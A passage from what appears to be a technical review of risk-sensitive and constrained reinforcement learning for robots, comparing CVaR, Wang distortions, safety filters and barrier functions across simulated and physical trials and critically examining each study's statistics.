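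The speed tasks are less favourable to UCP. On the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, UCP went over budget in 39.5% of runs, compared with 25.7% for the ordinary CMDP variant. However, its overruns were smaller, with an average cost of 27.6 in those runs, against 42.3 for the CMDP variant. A designer would prefer UCP on this task if the size of violations mattered more than their number.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that some of UCP's advantage over existing methods comes from standard techniques rather than its constraint. These include its distributional critic and its use of rewards from several steps at once. The ordinary CMDP variant shares both techniques, and on the pushing task where UCP earned 11.3, it earned 13.9 at an average cost of 25.3, just over the limit.

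Choosing the budget after training works, but the return lost by lowering it varies by task. Cutting the budget from 25 to 0 for the goal-reaching car lowered the same policy's return from 33.3 to 26.2 and its average cost from 11.0 to 1.5. On a task where the car presses buttons, the same change reduced the return from 6.4 to 0.1. An extended version of UCP has separate budgets for different kinds of harm, which in a harder goal-reaching task were entering hazardous areas, touching vases and moving them. With a budget of 15 for each, it earned a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while the version with one shared budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

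Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer no guarantee of optimality for UCP. Existing results on optimal policies assume a discounted stock, but UCP uses an undiscounted one because the discounted version performed much worse in the experiments.

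## Experiments in simulation

Utility-constrained policy optimisation relies on a distributional critic, as do many methods that train a robot to optimise a risk measure. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean return from each state, which isn't enough to compute CVaR. A distributional critic predicts the full distribution of returns, so a training program can apply a distortion risk measure to it. In simulation, researchers can let the robot fail thousands of times and count the failures.

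### From predicted quantiles to a cautious policy

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that represents the return from state s by N equally likely numbers, φ₁(s) to φ_N(s), in increasing order. The numbers estimate quantiles, the levels below which given fractions of returns fall. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, a program can raise its estimate by a small step whenever a return is higher and lower it by a step nine times as large whenever a return is lower. The estimate stops drifting when a tenth of returns lie below it.

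A distortion function g then turns the equal probabilities into unequal weights. The weighted sum is the risk-adjusted value of the state:

V(s) = Σₖ [g(k/N) − g((k−1)/N)] φₖ(s)

For CVaR at level α, the function is

g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1)

Groom and colleagues also use the Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing:

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At β = 0 the weights stay equal. A positive β shifts weight to the low returns, and a negative β shifts it to the high ones, which makes the robot seek risk. For positive β the function is concave, so the measure satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms.

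Suppose a robot at the foot of a rubble pile can step onto the slabs or turn towards a detour. If it steps onto the slabs, the critic predicts the five returns in the first column.

| Predicted return | Equal weights | CVaR, α = 0.4 | Wang, β = 1 | Wang, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.033 |
| −20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.072 |
| −15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| −10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.210 |
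| −5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.563 |
| Weighted value | −30 | −60 | −63.2 | −11.5 |

If the robot turns towards the detour, all five predictions are −40, so the value is −40 under any weights. The slabs therefore have the higher value under equal weights and the risk-seeking weights, while the detour has the higher value under CVaR and the Wang distortion at β = 1.

The policy learns this preference from each action's advantage, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Groom and colleagues use a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If both moves earn the same immediate reward and discounting is ignored, the slabs' advantage is 10 higher than the detour's under equal weights and 23 lower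 at β = 1.

The policy also receives β as an input. During training, the program draws β at random between −1 and 1, so a single network learns to act differently at different values. An operator or a planning program can then change this risk setting while the robot works. For CVaR policies, the program draws α between 0.01 and 1.

Five quantiles would be too few for the original rubble route. Each covers a fifth of the runs, so all five would be −10 and the 2% of runs that end in a fall would not appear. Groom and colleagues use 200 quantiles, four of which would represent falls. CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the lowest 20 quantiles, four at −200 and sixteen at −10. The result is −48, which matches the exact cost of 48. Under the Wang distortion, the robot takes the detour once β exceeds about 0.33. At β = 1, the 2% chance of a fall is weighted as 14.6%.

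At each state, the method applies the same setting to the distribution of the remaining return. Lim and Malik criticised similar methods for optimising neither static nor nested CVaR, and Groom and colleagues do not prove that their policies optimise either.

### A mobile robot with an adjustable risk setting

Groom and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Toyota HSR, a wheeled base with an arm and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. A policy trained directly on the camera images failed to learn, probably because rendering the images took so much graphics memory that they could simulate only a few robots at once. They therefore trained in two stages. A "teacher" policy learned by reinforcement from exact measurements of the surrounding heights, which the simulator supplies but a real robot does not have. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's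 actions from the depth images. The teacher drove the robot for the first 600 episodes, and the student drove it afterwards so that it also learned what to do in states its own mistakes led to.

In the navigation task, the robot had to bring its gripper to a target while avoiding fixed obstacles and a cylinder that moved at random. A collision ended the run with a penalty. In the pick task, it had to grasp a cube on a table, lift it to a goal and keep it there, earning reward at every step. A run ended with a penalty if the robot's base hit something, or if the robot dropped the cube or pushed it too far away. Each evaluation consisted of 800 runs, 25 in each of 32 environments.

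The students with a risk setting performed about as well as risk-neutral ones. To find effects that the reward's many terms might hide, Groom and colleagues ran the policies 800 times on a single hard instance of the pick task, with the cube deep on the table near the limit of the robot's reach, and averaged the worst 20% of returns. Cautious settings did better on this measure. Risk-seeking settings had a higher mean over all runs because the robot grasped sooner and had more time to collect reward at the goal, but the hurried grasps were sometimes poor. The method should produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single cube position.

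The students also seem to have learned the teacher's risk-sensitive behavior. In the navigation task, the gap between teacher and student on the heavily weighted reward terms stayed about the same across risk settings. The gap varied more for minor terms, such as penalties on acceleration.

CVaR was less successful than the Wang distortion. Groom and colleagues could not train a CVaR policy on the pick task. Plain PPO with an ordinary critic also failed, but the Wang and risk-neutral policies, which had distributional critics, learned the task. CVaR policies did learn to navigate, but their performance collapsed when α was below 0.05. Groom and colleagues suspect that values based on such a small part of the distribution are too noisy. This is plausible because the value depends on only ten of the 200 quantiles at α = 0.05, and on two at α = 0.01.

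The Wang policies had a milder problem at the ends of their range, β = 1 and β = −1, where the risk setting had less effect than the trend at moderate settings suggested. An operator who chooses the most cautious setting may therefore get less caution than expected. Groom and colleagues did not test any of the policies on a physical robot.

All these settings act on the spread of returns that the critic predicts, and Groom and colleagues acknowledge that they treat this spread as pure chance. Like CVaR's multipliers, a cautious setting cannot add an outcome that the critic has missed. Suppose a critic trained on dry floors wrongly predicts returns of −12, −11, −10, −10 and −9 for a wet floor. The most cautious Wang setting lowers the value only from −10.4 to −11.3, so the robot keeps walking.

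The spread of the predicted returns can also reflect differences in the policy, not just randomness in the environment, because the critic in this study does not receive β and its predictions therefore mix the returns of cautious and reckless versions of the policy.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, interpret the spread in the same way. Their critic replaces the fixed set of quantiles with a flow model, a network that gradually transforms random noise into samples from the return distribution. They treat the variance of these samples as noise in the environment and concentrate training on the transitions where the variance is high. Over 62 benchmark tasks, they report average success rates 1.3 times those of earlier methods. This shows that a detailed critic can improve ordinary learning, but they measured success rather than caution.

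### Why tail objectives train poorly

A more direct way to optimise CVaR needs no critic. The program runs the current policy N times, keeps the worst fraction α of the runs and adjusts the policy to make them less likely. It weights each of these runs in proportion to how far its return falls below the best return among them. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that this method learns slowly because, at α = 0.1 for example, it discards nine tenths of the data and keeps only failures or near-failures.

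If a robot always crosses the rubble, with 20 runs per update and α = 0.1, two thirds of the batches contain no fall. In those batches all 20 returns are −10, so the worst two are no worse than the threshold and the policy does not change. Most of the other batches contain a single fall, and that run alone determines the update.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem called "blindness to success". Suppose a robot in a maze reaches the goal in 18 of 20 runs and runs out of time in the other two, with a return of −100 each. The program discards the 18 successes, so the robot learns nothing from the strategy that worked. It could still learn from the two failures if one were worse than the other, but their returns are the same, so the update is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that training stalls in this way whenever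 all the returns in the tail are identical. A legged robot that has not yet learned to walk can easily stall in the same way if every fall carries the same penalty.

To correct this blindness, they start training close to the ordinary mean, so that successes count, and gradually tighten α to its target. They also sample dangerous situations more often than these would normally occur, so that the program wastes less data. Luo and Delage point out that this sampling requires some control over the environment's randomness. That control is available in a simulator but not in a damaged building.

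*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but caps high returns. The ideal cap is the VaR of the best policy's return. In the rubble example at α = 0.1, the best policy always takes the detour, so the cap is −18. A safe crossing of the rubble then counts as −18 instead of −10, and the rubble's mean falls to −21.6, below the detour's −18. The robot now prefers the detour even though the program maximises an ordinary mean. Mead and colleagues report a significant improvement over the direct method in several environments, but results in some environments were sensitive to the lowest cap allowed. Capping also does not help with rare events, since the two routes look equally good in a batch without a fall.

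CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so Luo and Delage combine the usual CVaR update with an update for these VaRs. The VaR update can use all the runs because VaR allows a backward calculation. The objective stays the same, and they can gradually reduce the weight of the VaR update during training. They have not shown that the VaR updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

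The experiments compared the methods in three simulated domains, each with a region of noisy rewards that a risk-averse robot should avoid. In a maze, the shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has the same mean as the other cells' but a standard deviation of 30. A lunar lander receives a random extra reward if it lands on the right half of the ground, and a cart balancing a pole receives noisy rewards if it moves too far to the right. Each update used 20 runs, and the training was repeated ten times.

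| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct CVaR method | Learns no reasonable policy | Learns more slowly than capping | Learns slowly but avoids the noise |
| Rewards weighted by a predicted chance of ending in the tail (Kim and Min) | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return, does not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, cautious path in only some repetitions | High return, does not reliably avoid the noise | High return, does not reliably avoid the noise |
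| Mixture with a risk-neutral policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the direct method | Faster than the direct method, slower than the others |
| CVaR with VaR updates | High return, reliably cautious | High return, lands on the left almost every time | High return, avoids the noise |

Return capping had an advantage in the maze because Luo and Delage supplied the correct cap, which a designer with a new robot would have to estimate. The new method did best in all three domains, but these domains are simple. Their hazard is random noise that Luo and Delage added to the score to make the risk-averse policy easy to recognise, and it corresponds to no physical event. They left out some more complex simulated robots because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made risk aversion hard to identify.

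### Constraints on the riskiest moments

Other experiments put the risk measure in a constraint. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a family of measures that generalise the budget formula for CVaR:

ρ(Z) = min over w of { w + E[g(Z − w)] }

The function g sets how strongly an overrun counts, and g(x) = max(x, 0)/α gives CVaR.

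They apply the measure to individual time steps, whereas the overrun limit of Moghimi and Ávila Pires applies to the total of each run. If the constrained quantity is speed, CVaR at 0.1 is roughly the average speed over the fastest tenth of all time steps. One robot might drive too fast for a tenth of every run, and another throughout one run in ten. Without discounting, both have the same CVaR, although only the second spends entire runs at a dangerous speed.

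For a fixed w, this is an ordinary constrained problem with modified rewards, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it. An outer loop adjusts w and a penalty for violations. Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure does not worsen the solution if, for a range of w around the best value, some policy meets the constraints with some margin. The method takes a lot of computation because each adjustment of w and the penalty requires training a nearly optimal policy.

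They tested it on Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with the benchmark's simplest robot. The results are averages over the last ten evaluation runs. Plain PPO has no constraint.

| Task | Safety cost, PPO | Safety cost, CVaR constraint | Return, PPO | Return, CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press buttons | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Move in a circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Reach goals | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
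| Push an object | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Ten runs per task are too few to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the method can strictly prevent violations. If runs are independent, a robot that violates the constraint in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a violation. The constraint's effect on return also varied widely between tasks. Compared with plain PPO, the constrained robot got a higher return when pushing an object but a nearly 90% lower return when pressing buttons.

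It is also unclear how much the risk measure contributed. In these tasks the constrained quantity is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise. If a robot spends a share p of its steps in violation, CVaR at level α is p/α as long as p is below α. A CVaR limit of 0.5 at α = 0.1 therefore allows at most 5% of steps to be unsafe, and a CMDP with a 5% limit would impose the same condition. For a continuous quantity such as speed, a CVaR limit does differ from a limit on the average, because it depends on how fast the robot moves in its fastest moments.

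### Moving obstacles and crowds

The braking filter described earlier treats a robot at rest as safe, but a moving obstacle can still hit a stationary robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) therefore train a backup policy that makes a robot arm dodge obstacles. Before the arm carries out an action from its task policy, a background simulation checks whether the arm would collide if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. If so, the arm takes the backup policy's action instead.

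The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, a model space station and an asteroid orbit the robot arm on fixed paths. In the second, balls fly at the arm from random directions. In the third, a person reaches for random points without paying attention to the arm. The table gives the average time to a collision when the task policy acts at random.

| Environment | No backup | Braking as backup | Dodging, 2-second look-ahead | The same, with obstacle motion known |
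|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | Over 2,000 s | Already known |
| Thrown balls | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160 s | 165 s |
| Person | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72 s | Over 2,000 s |

The last two columns show how much the person's unpredictability matters. The arm can nearly always avoid a hand if it is given the hand's movements in advance, but it collides after about a minute when it has to predict them. Giving it the balls' paths in advance makes little difference, because no position is safe from them for long.

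Computing a two-second look-ahead took more than twice as long as the motion itself, which is too slow for real use. Kiemel and colleagues replaced it with a risk network. They started many simulated runs from random states with a random action, let the backup policy continue for two seconds and recorded whether a collision followed. They trained the network on these records to predict the probability of a collision. The backup policy takes over whenever this probability exceeds a threshold.

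The threshold works like a chance constraint on the next two seconds, except that the probability is a learned estimate and may be wrong. Lowering the threshold makes the arm safer and slower. When the arm had to reach targets beside the person, it reached 0.79 targets per second with one threshold and collided every 96 seconds on average. With a stricter threshold, the arm reached 0.49 targets per second and collided every 191 seconds on average. When the task was throwing balls into moving hoops, the same backup and risk networks gave an average time to collision of over 20,000 seconds. A collision rate for this filter is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. The risk network doesn't distinguish light collisions from hard ones.

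Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, extend control barrier functions to crowds whose movements are partly random. The ordinary filter requires the rate of change of the barrier function h, plus k times h, to be at least zero. When an obstacle may swerve, this sum is random, and DiffCVaR requires the average of its lowest fraction α to be at least zero. If the sum has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition is

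μ ≥ σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the standard normal density. At α = 0.1 the mean must be at least 1.75 standard deviations above zero, which limits the probability of a violation to 4%. At α = 0.5 the requirement falls to 0.8 standard deviations and the probability can reach 21%.

The policy proposes a motion and chooses a level α and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. A quadratic program then filters the proposal by finding the closest motion that satisfies the conditions. Training adjusts the policy through this filter, so the policy learns how the filter will change its proposals. The designer sets only a total for the levels, and the policy learns from the reward how to allocate it. The reward adds 20 for reaching the goal and subtracts 20 for a collision, so the designer has also set how much a collision counts relative to reaching the goal.

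In tests with 20 moving obstacles on a 12-metre square, a robot using DiffCVaR reached its goal in 97.0% of 500 runs and collided in 2.6%. A similar trained filter that ignored the randomness succeeded in 83.2% of runs, and an ordinary learned policy with a filter added after training succeeded in 65.0%. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR succeeded in 88.2% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the policy with the added filter.

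Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the safety layer, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of runs. With fixed risk levels and fixed distances, it succeeded in 84.8%. Adapting only the risk levels gave 85.4%, a difference well within chance for 500 runs, while adapting only the distances gave 92.0%. So adapting the risk level helped noticeably only when the distances were adapted too. The paper's two tables give the same success rate for the full method but different travel times, 6.9 seconds in one and 14.4 in the other.

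A theorem bounds the method's probability of a collision over a whole run, but at the experiment's settings the bound is too weak to be useful. The levels for the three nearest obstacles add up to 0.5, so the theorem guarantees at best about an 80% chance of staying safe in each tenth of a second. Over 70 such steps, the guaranteed probability falls below one in a million. A 95% guarantee over the whole run would require the levels to total about 0.0007. The program may also relax the conditions when no motion satisfies them all. The 97% therefore rests on measurements in one simulator, without support from the theorem.

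### Constraints for robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. SafeVLA, from 2025, treats the further training of such a model as a CMDP. *VLSA* (2025) credits SafeVLA with improving safety but objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft goal and enforces no boundary once the robot is running. The same objection applies to any CMDP. *VLSA* instead adds a safety filter to a model that has already been trained.

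*ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training so that the robot learns from images which states it can still keep safe, maximises reward in those states and switches to recovery near unsafe ones. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, its reported total safety cost is 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate is 0.13 higher. The safety scores come from a vision-language model that rates scenes against a written rubric, so the rubric's wording partly defines risk. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates future safety costs before the robot acts, using a learned video model that predicts the consequences of an action. The constraint does not cover hazards that the rater or the video model misses.

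### Hazards and noise chosen by the designer

A simulator lets a researcher change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Kiemel and colleagues could give the arm advance knowledge of the person's movements, and Wang and colleagues could rerun a crowd with one part of the controller removed. Neither experiment would be possible with real people. Such comparisons are good evidence about which part of a method has an effect.

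Experiments in simulation are weak evidence about how often a real robot will fail, because the designer decides how things go wrong in the simulation. Lee and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to the robot's actions in a simulator where the same action would otherwise always have the same result. Wang and colleagues gave their controller the exact parameters of the obstacles' random movements to isolate the effect of the safety layer. A real robot would have to estimate those parameters. If the true standard deviation were twice the estimate, a condition set at α = 0.1 would allow a violation with probability 19% instead of 4%.

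Groom and colleagues used domain randomisation, a common precaution that randomly varies properties of the simulator during training. This represents some of what the designer doesn't know about those properties as random variation, which the critic can learn, but only within the ranges the designer has chosen.

The designer also decides how bad each outcome is. In Groom and colleagues' navigation task, the reward for reaching the goal is 150 and the penalty for a collision is 5, both scaled by the same factor. A collision also brings a further penalty that depends on the time remaining. The worst returns therefore come mostly from failing to reach the goal, whether the robot hit something or ran out of time. A setting that improves the worst 20% of these returns does not necessarily make collisions rarer.

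Even thousands of runs provide little information about very rare events. If 800 independent runs contained no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would narrow this range, but only for the simulated world. Kiemel and colleagues ran one of their policies on a physical arm, but they assumed that the space station and the asteroid moved as they had in training.

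## Trials on physical robots

Trials on a physical robot can reveal failures that nobody built into the simulator, because the designer does not choose the friction, sensor errors or wear. But each run takes time and may break something, so researchers who test a policy thousands of times in simulation often report only ten or twenty runs on hardware. That can be enough to show that a risk setting changes what a robot does, but rarely enough to estimate how often it fails.

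### Grasping objects from a bin

In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) applied distortion risk measures to robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. To their knowledge, nobody had tried these measures on real robots before. They replaced the ordinary critic in QT-Opt, an existing grasping algorithm, with a distributional one, so that the arm could choose the action with the best risk-adjusted value. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.01 for each time step.

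All the policies learned from the same recordings of about 560,000 runs, collected over five months. To test each policy, seven robot arms each made six grasp attempts in a row on a bin of six objects, without putting back the objects they removed. Each arm did this five times, for a total of 210 attempts per policy. Bodnar and colleagues also counted how many gripper fingers broke.

| Policy | Successful grasps | Broken fingers |
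|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic (QT-Opt) | 70.0% | 4 |
| Distributional critic, risk-neutral (two versions) | 79.5%, 82.0% | 4 in total |
| Distributional critic, risk-averse (three distortions) | 83.8%, 85.2%, 87.6% | 1 in total |
| Distributional critic, risk-seeking | 78.1% | 4 |

Most of the improvement over QT-Opt came from the distributional critic. The best risk-averse policy, which used a Wang distortion, succeeded on only 12 more grasps out of 210 than the better risk-neutral version. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, and choosing the best of several risk-averse policies makes a chance gap more likely.

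The broken fingers are more relevant to safety, although the reward did not include them. The risk-seeking policy often hit the bin and the objects hard. The risk-averse policies tended to reposition the gripper or move objects before grasping. One, using CVaR at 0.4, released badly held objects and grasped them again. Caution about failed grasps may therefore also have protected the hardware, but a designer could not count on it to prevent damage unrelated to grasping.

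Bodnar and colleagues concede that too few fingers broke for the differences to be statistically significant. The three risk-neutral policies broke eight fingers and the three risk-averse ones broke one, but four of the eight were broken by QT-Opt, which also differs from the risk-averse policies in lacking a distributional critic. Without QT-Opt, the risk-neutral policies broke four fingers in 420 grasps and the risk-averse policies broke one in 630. If risk aversion made no difference, there would be about a 9% chance of a split at least this favourable to the risk-averse policies.

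The risk-averse arms also had trouble with paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp. They often kept looking for a better position without attempting a grasp. In simulation, training with CVaR at 0.25 was unstable because the arm could avoid a failed grasp by ending the run at once.

### A quadruped that may stop at a step

In the grasping trial, the designers fixed the level of caution for each policy. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023), an operator sets it and can change it while the robot walks. The robot, ANYmal, has four legs and senses the height of the ground around it. The method uses a Wang distortion and a risk setting β, and is much the same as the one Groom and colleagues later used for a mobile arm. The robot is rewarded mainly for following the commanded velocity, with penalties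 for collisions and energy use and a bonus for staying "alive".

During training, β varied between −1.5 and 1.5. On the rubble, a robot at the most cautious setting would treat a 2% chance of a fall as 29%, while one at the most risk-seeking setting would treat it as about 0.02%.

Schneider and colleagues first steered a simulated robot through an obstacle course. They describe the results in words, without counts.

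| Obstacle | Risk-averse setting | Risk-seeking setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steep stairs down, 25 cm steps | Descended safely every time | Fell in most attempts |
| Barrier, 55 cm high | Did not climb | Always tried and usually got over, but sometimes got stuck or fell |
| Pit, 85 cm deep | Did not step in | Always stepped in, often crashed |

The shortest route to the goal includes all three obstacles, and no single risk setting suits them all. The operator should choose a risk-averse setting for the stairs, then switch to risk-seeking for the barrier and the pit. A risk-averse robot has to walk around the barrier and never enters the pit. If a survivor is lying in the pit, a rescue team may accept a likely crash to get the robot there. The operator has to make that judgement, because the reward doesn't account for survivors, and must also recognise each obstacle in time to change the setting.

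In the hardware test, the robot was commanded to walk up a 27-centimetre step and a 41-centimetre step at 1.2 metres per second. A refusal means that the robot did not try, and a failure means that it tried but did not get up. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit eight trials per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, although the paper's text gives seven for the lower and eight for the higher. The paper also uses the sign of β inconsistently, with positive values meaning caution in its formulas but risk-seeking in its table of hardware results.

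| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

The results at the higher step are clear evidence that the setting changes behaviour on a real robot. If the setting had no effect, a difference of six refusals to none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Refusing was also the right choice, since every attempt at the higher step failed.

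On the lower step, the risk-seeking setting had the most successes and the fewest failures. A hesitant attempt at a climbable step can be worse than a bold one. But chance could easily produce a gap between five successes in eight trials and two in eight. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, puts the 95% margin of error for ten trials at about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and eight trials give a wider margin. The table also doesn't record severity, so a failure could be a stumble or a heavy fall.

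Schneider and colleagues also tried to adjust caution through the reward in simulation. When they reduced the weight on following commands to zero, the robot learned to stop walking. When they applied the Wang distortion to the reward terms instead of the predicted returns, they could train a policy only for β between −0.25 and 0.25, and its returns were much lower. Both results favour the distributional method, but the researchers trained each method only once for this comparison.

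### Choosing a level of caution by trying levels out

An operator may not know which value of α suits the terrain. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, therefore trained a family of policies for different values and used an algorithm to choose among them according to the returns the robot obtained with each.

Each policy maximises mean return subject to a lower limit on the CVaR of return. Unlike the limits discussed earlier, this one changes during training, because the program keeps resetting it to a running average of the current policy's VaR, here the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α. CVaR can never exceed this VaR, so once returns have settled, a policy meets the limit only if all its returns within the worst fraction are the same. In the rubble example at α = 0.1, always taking the rubble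 fails to meet the limit, with a CVaR of −48 against a VaR of −10. A robot that fell on every run, with a return of −200 each time, would meet it exactly. The constraint therefore works as extra weight on bad returns during training, and nobody has to state how bad a tail is acceptable. The reward has nine terms, mostly for following commands and moving smoothly, and none specifically penalises a fall.

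Zeng and Dixit trained five such policies, with α from 0.05 to 0.75, and an ordinary PPO policy on flat simulated ground. They then tested them in eight simulated settings that the training had not included:

- The most cautious policies did best with drifting velocity measurements, delayed joint commands, rough ground and random pushes.
- The policy with α = 0.25 did best with changed friction and with outdated sensor readings.
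- PPO did best with changed motor gains and on a 20-degree incline.

According to the abstract, the risk-aware policy has nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the baselines in unseen environments. The policy with α = 0.05 achieves this relative to PPO in two of the eight settings, drifting measurements and delayed commands.

Three of the policies controlled a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, on flat ground, on a ramp and on artificial grass with soft 11-centimetre cones hidden underneath. The trials took place under laboratory conditions, with a motion-capture system measuring the robot's velocity. The last column shows how often the selection algorithm chose each policy by the end of the algorithm's own seven trials on each terrain.

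| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Final share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
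| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 0.47 |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 runs per policy and terrain, but 15 runs cannot produce rates of 55, 70, 30 or 85%, whereas 20 runs could. With 20 runs each, a gap as large as the one between α = 0.25 and PPO on the ramp would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The gap between 85% and 55% on the grass would be less certain, since chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time.

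The results on the physical ramp also reverse those in simulation, where PPO did best on an incline. Simulation was more predictive for Bodnar and colleagues, whose grasping policies ranked in nearly the same order in the simulator as on the real arms.

The success rates combine different kinds of failure. The α = 0.05 policy often failed on the ramp because it could not climb, whereas PPO lost its balance. A rescue team may prefer a robot that stays at the bottom of a ramp to one that falls off it.

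The selection algorithm treats the policies as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. After a trial of each policy, it computes a score for each and runs the one with the highest:

score = X̄ + √(2s² ln(3/δ)/N) + 3R ln(3/δ)/N

X̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, N is the number of times it has run, R is the range of possible returns, and δ is a small number that shrinks as trials accumulate. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty. They are large for a policy that has rarely run, so the algorithm tries it again.

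On flat ground and on the ramp, the algorithm settled on the policy with the highest reward within 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes. On the grass, it did not settle on one policy. It ruled out α = 0.05, the policy with the best success rate, and divided its choices between two policies that fail in 40% and 45% of runs. This happened because a successful run on the grass lasts 80 seconds, so two minutes covers only one and a half such runs. That provides a lot of information about how well each policy follows commands, but little about how often the robot falls.

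Choosing the level of caution this way changes what α means. For Majumdar and Pavone, a risk measure expresses how much an owner minds bad outcomes, which the owner must decide before the robot acts. Here α only labels different ways of walking, and the choice among them is risk-neutral because it depends on mean return. The uncertainty bonus even favours policies whose returns are less well known, whereas an agent averse to epistemic uncertainty would penalise them. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm does not account for the risk of the trials themselves or favour safer policies with lower rewards.

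The rubble example shows the danger. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1,000 instead of 200. The rubble's mean cost is then 29.8, so even a risk-neutral robot should take the detour. But for a robot that learns by trial, each successful crossing has a cost of 10 and counts in favour of the rubble, and there is a 36% chance that its first fifty crossings all succeed. Trying out levels is reasonable when failures are frequent and do little damage, as with a small robot on artificial grass. It also assumes that conditions stay the same between trials, which may not be true in a damaged building.

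Other methods set the level without on-site trials. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on a simulated boat among obstacles and unseen currents. One method becomes more cautious as the nearest obstacle gets closer. The paper's own method scores each action by the least favourable weighting of its predicted returns, with a number ρ limiting how far the weights may differ from equal ones. At the paper's value of 0.005, a 2% chance of a fall would count as at most 3.6%, so the robot would still cross on the original rubble route.

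In the hardest setting, with 150 layouts, the boat reached its goal in 86.7% of runs with their method, 80.0% with the distance rule and 82.7% with risk-neutral choices. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A fixed CVaR level of 0.25 cut success to 8.7%, and the boat collided or left the area in 90.7% of runs. The most cautious level was therefore also the most dangerous, which is another reason not to assume that a lower α makes a robot safer. Zhang and colleagues also chose ρ by trial and error, but in simulation, where a crash does no damage.

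### Training with a safety filter and then removing it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive where the robot is safe, whereas the quadruped studies change how the robot weighs outcomes. Yang, Werner and colleagues used a barrier filter only in training, then ran the policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid without it. Their reasons are that errors in the robot's estimate of its own state make a filter unreliable and that humanoids have little computing power to spare.

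During training, the simulated robot carries out the filtered action, not the one the policy proposed. The program also subtracts reward whenever the filter has to intervene. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, the filter allows an approach speed of h per second, and the policy proposes 1 metre per second. The filter reduces the speed to 0.5. The reward term is

min(0.5 − 1, 0) + exp(−(1 − 0.5)²/σ²) − 1

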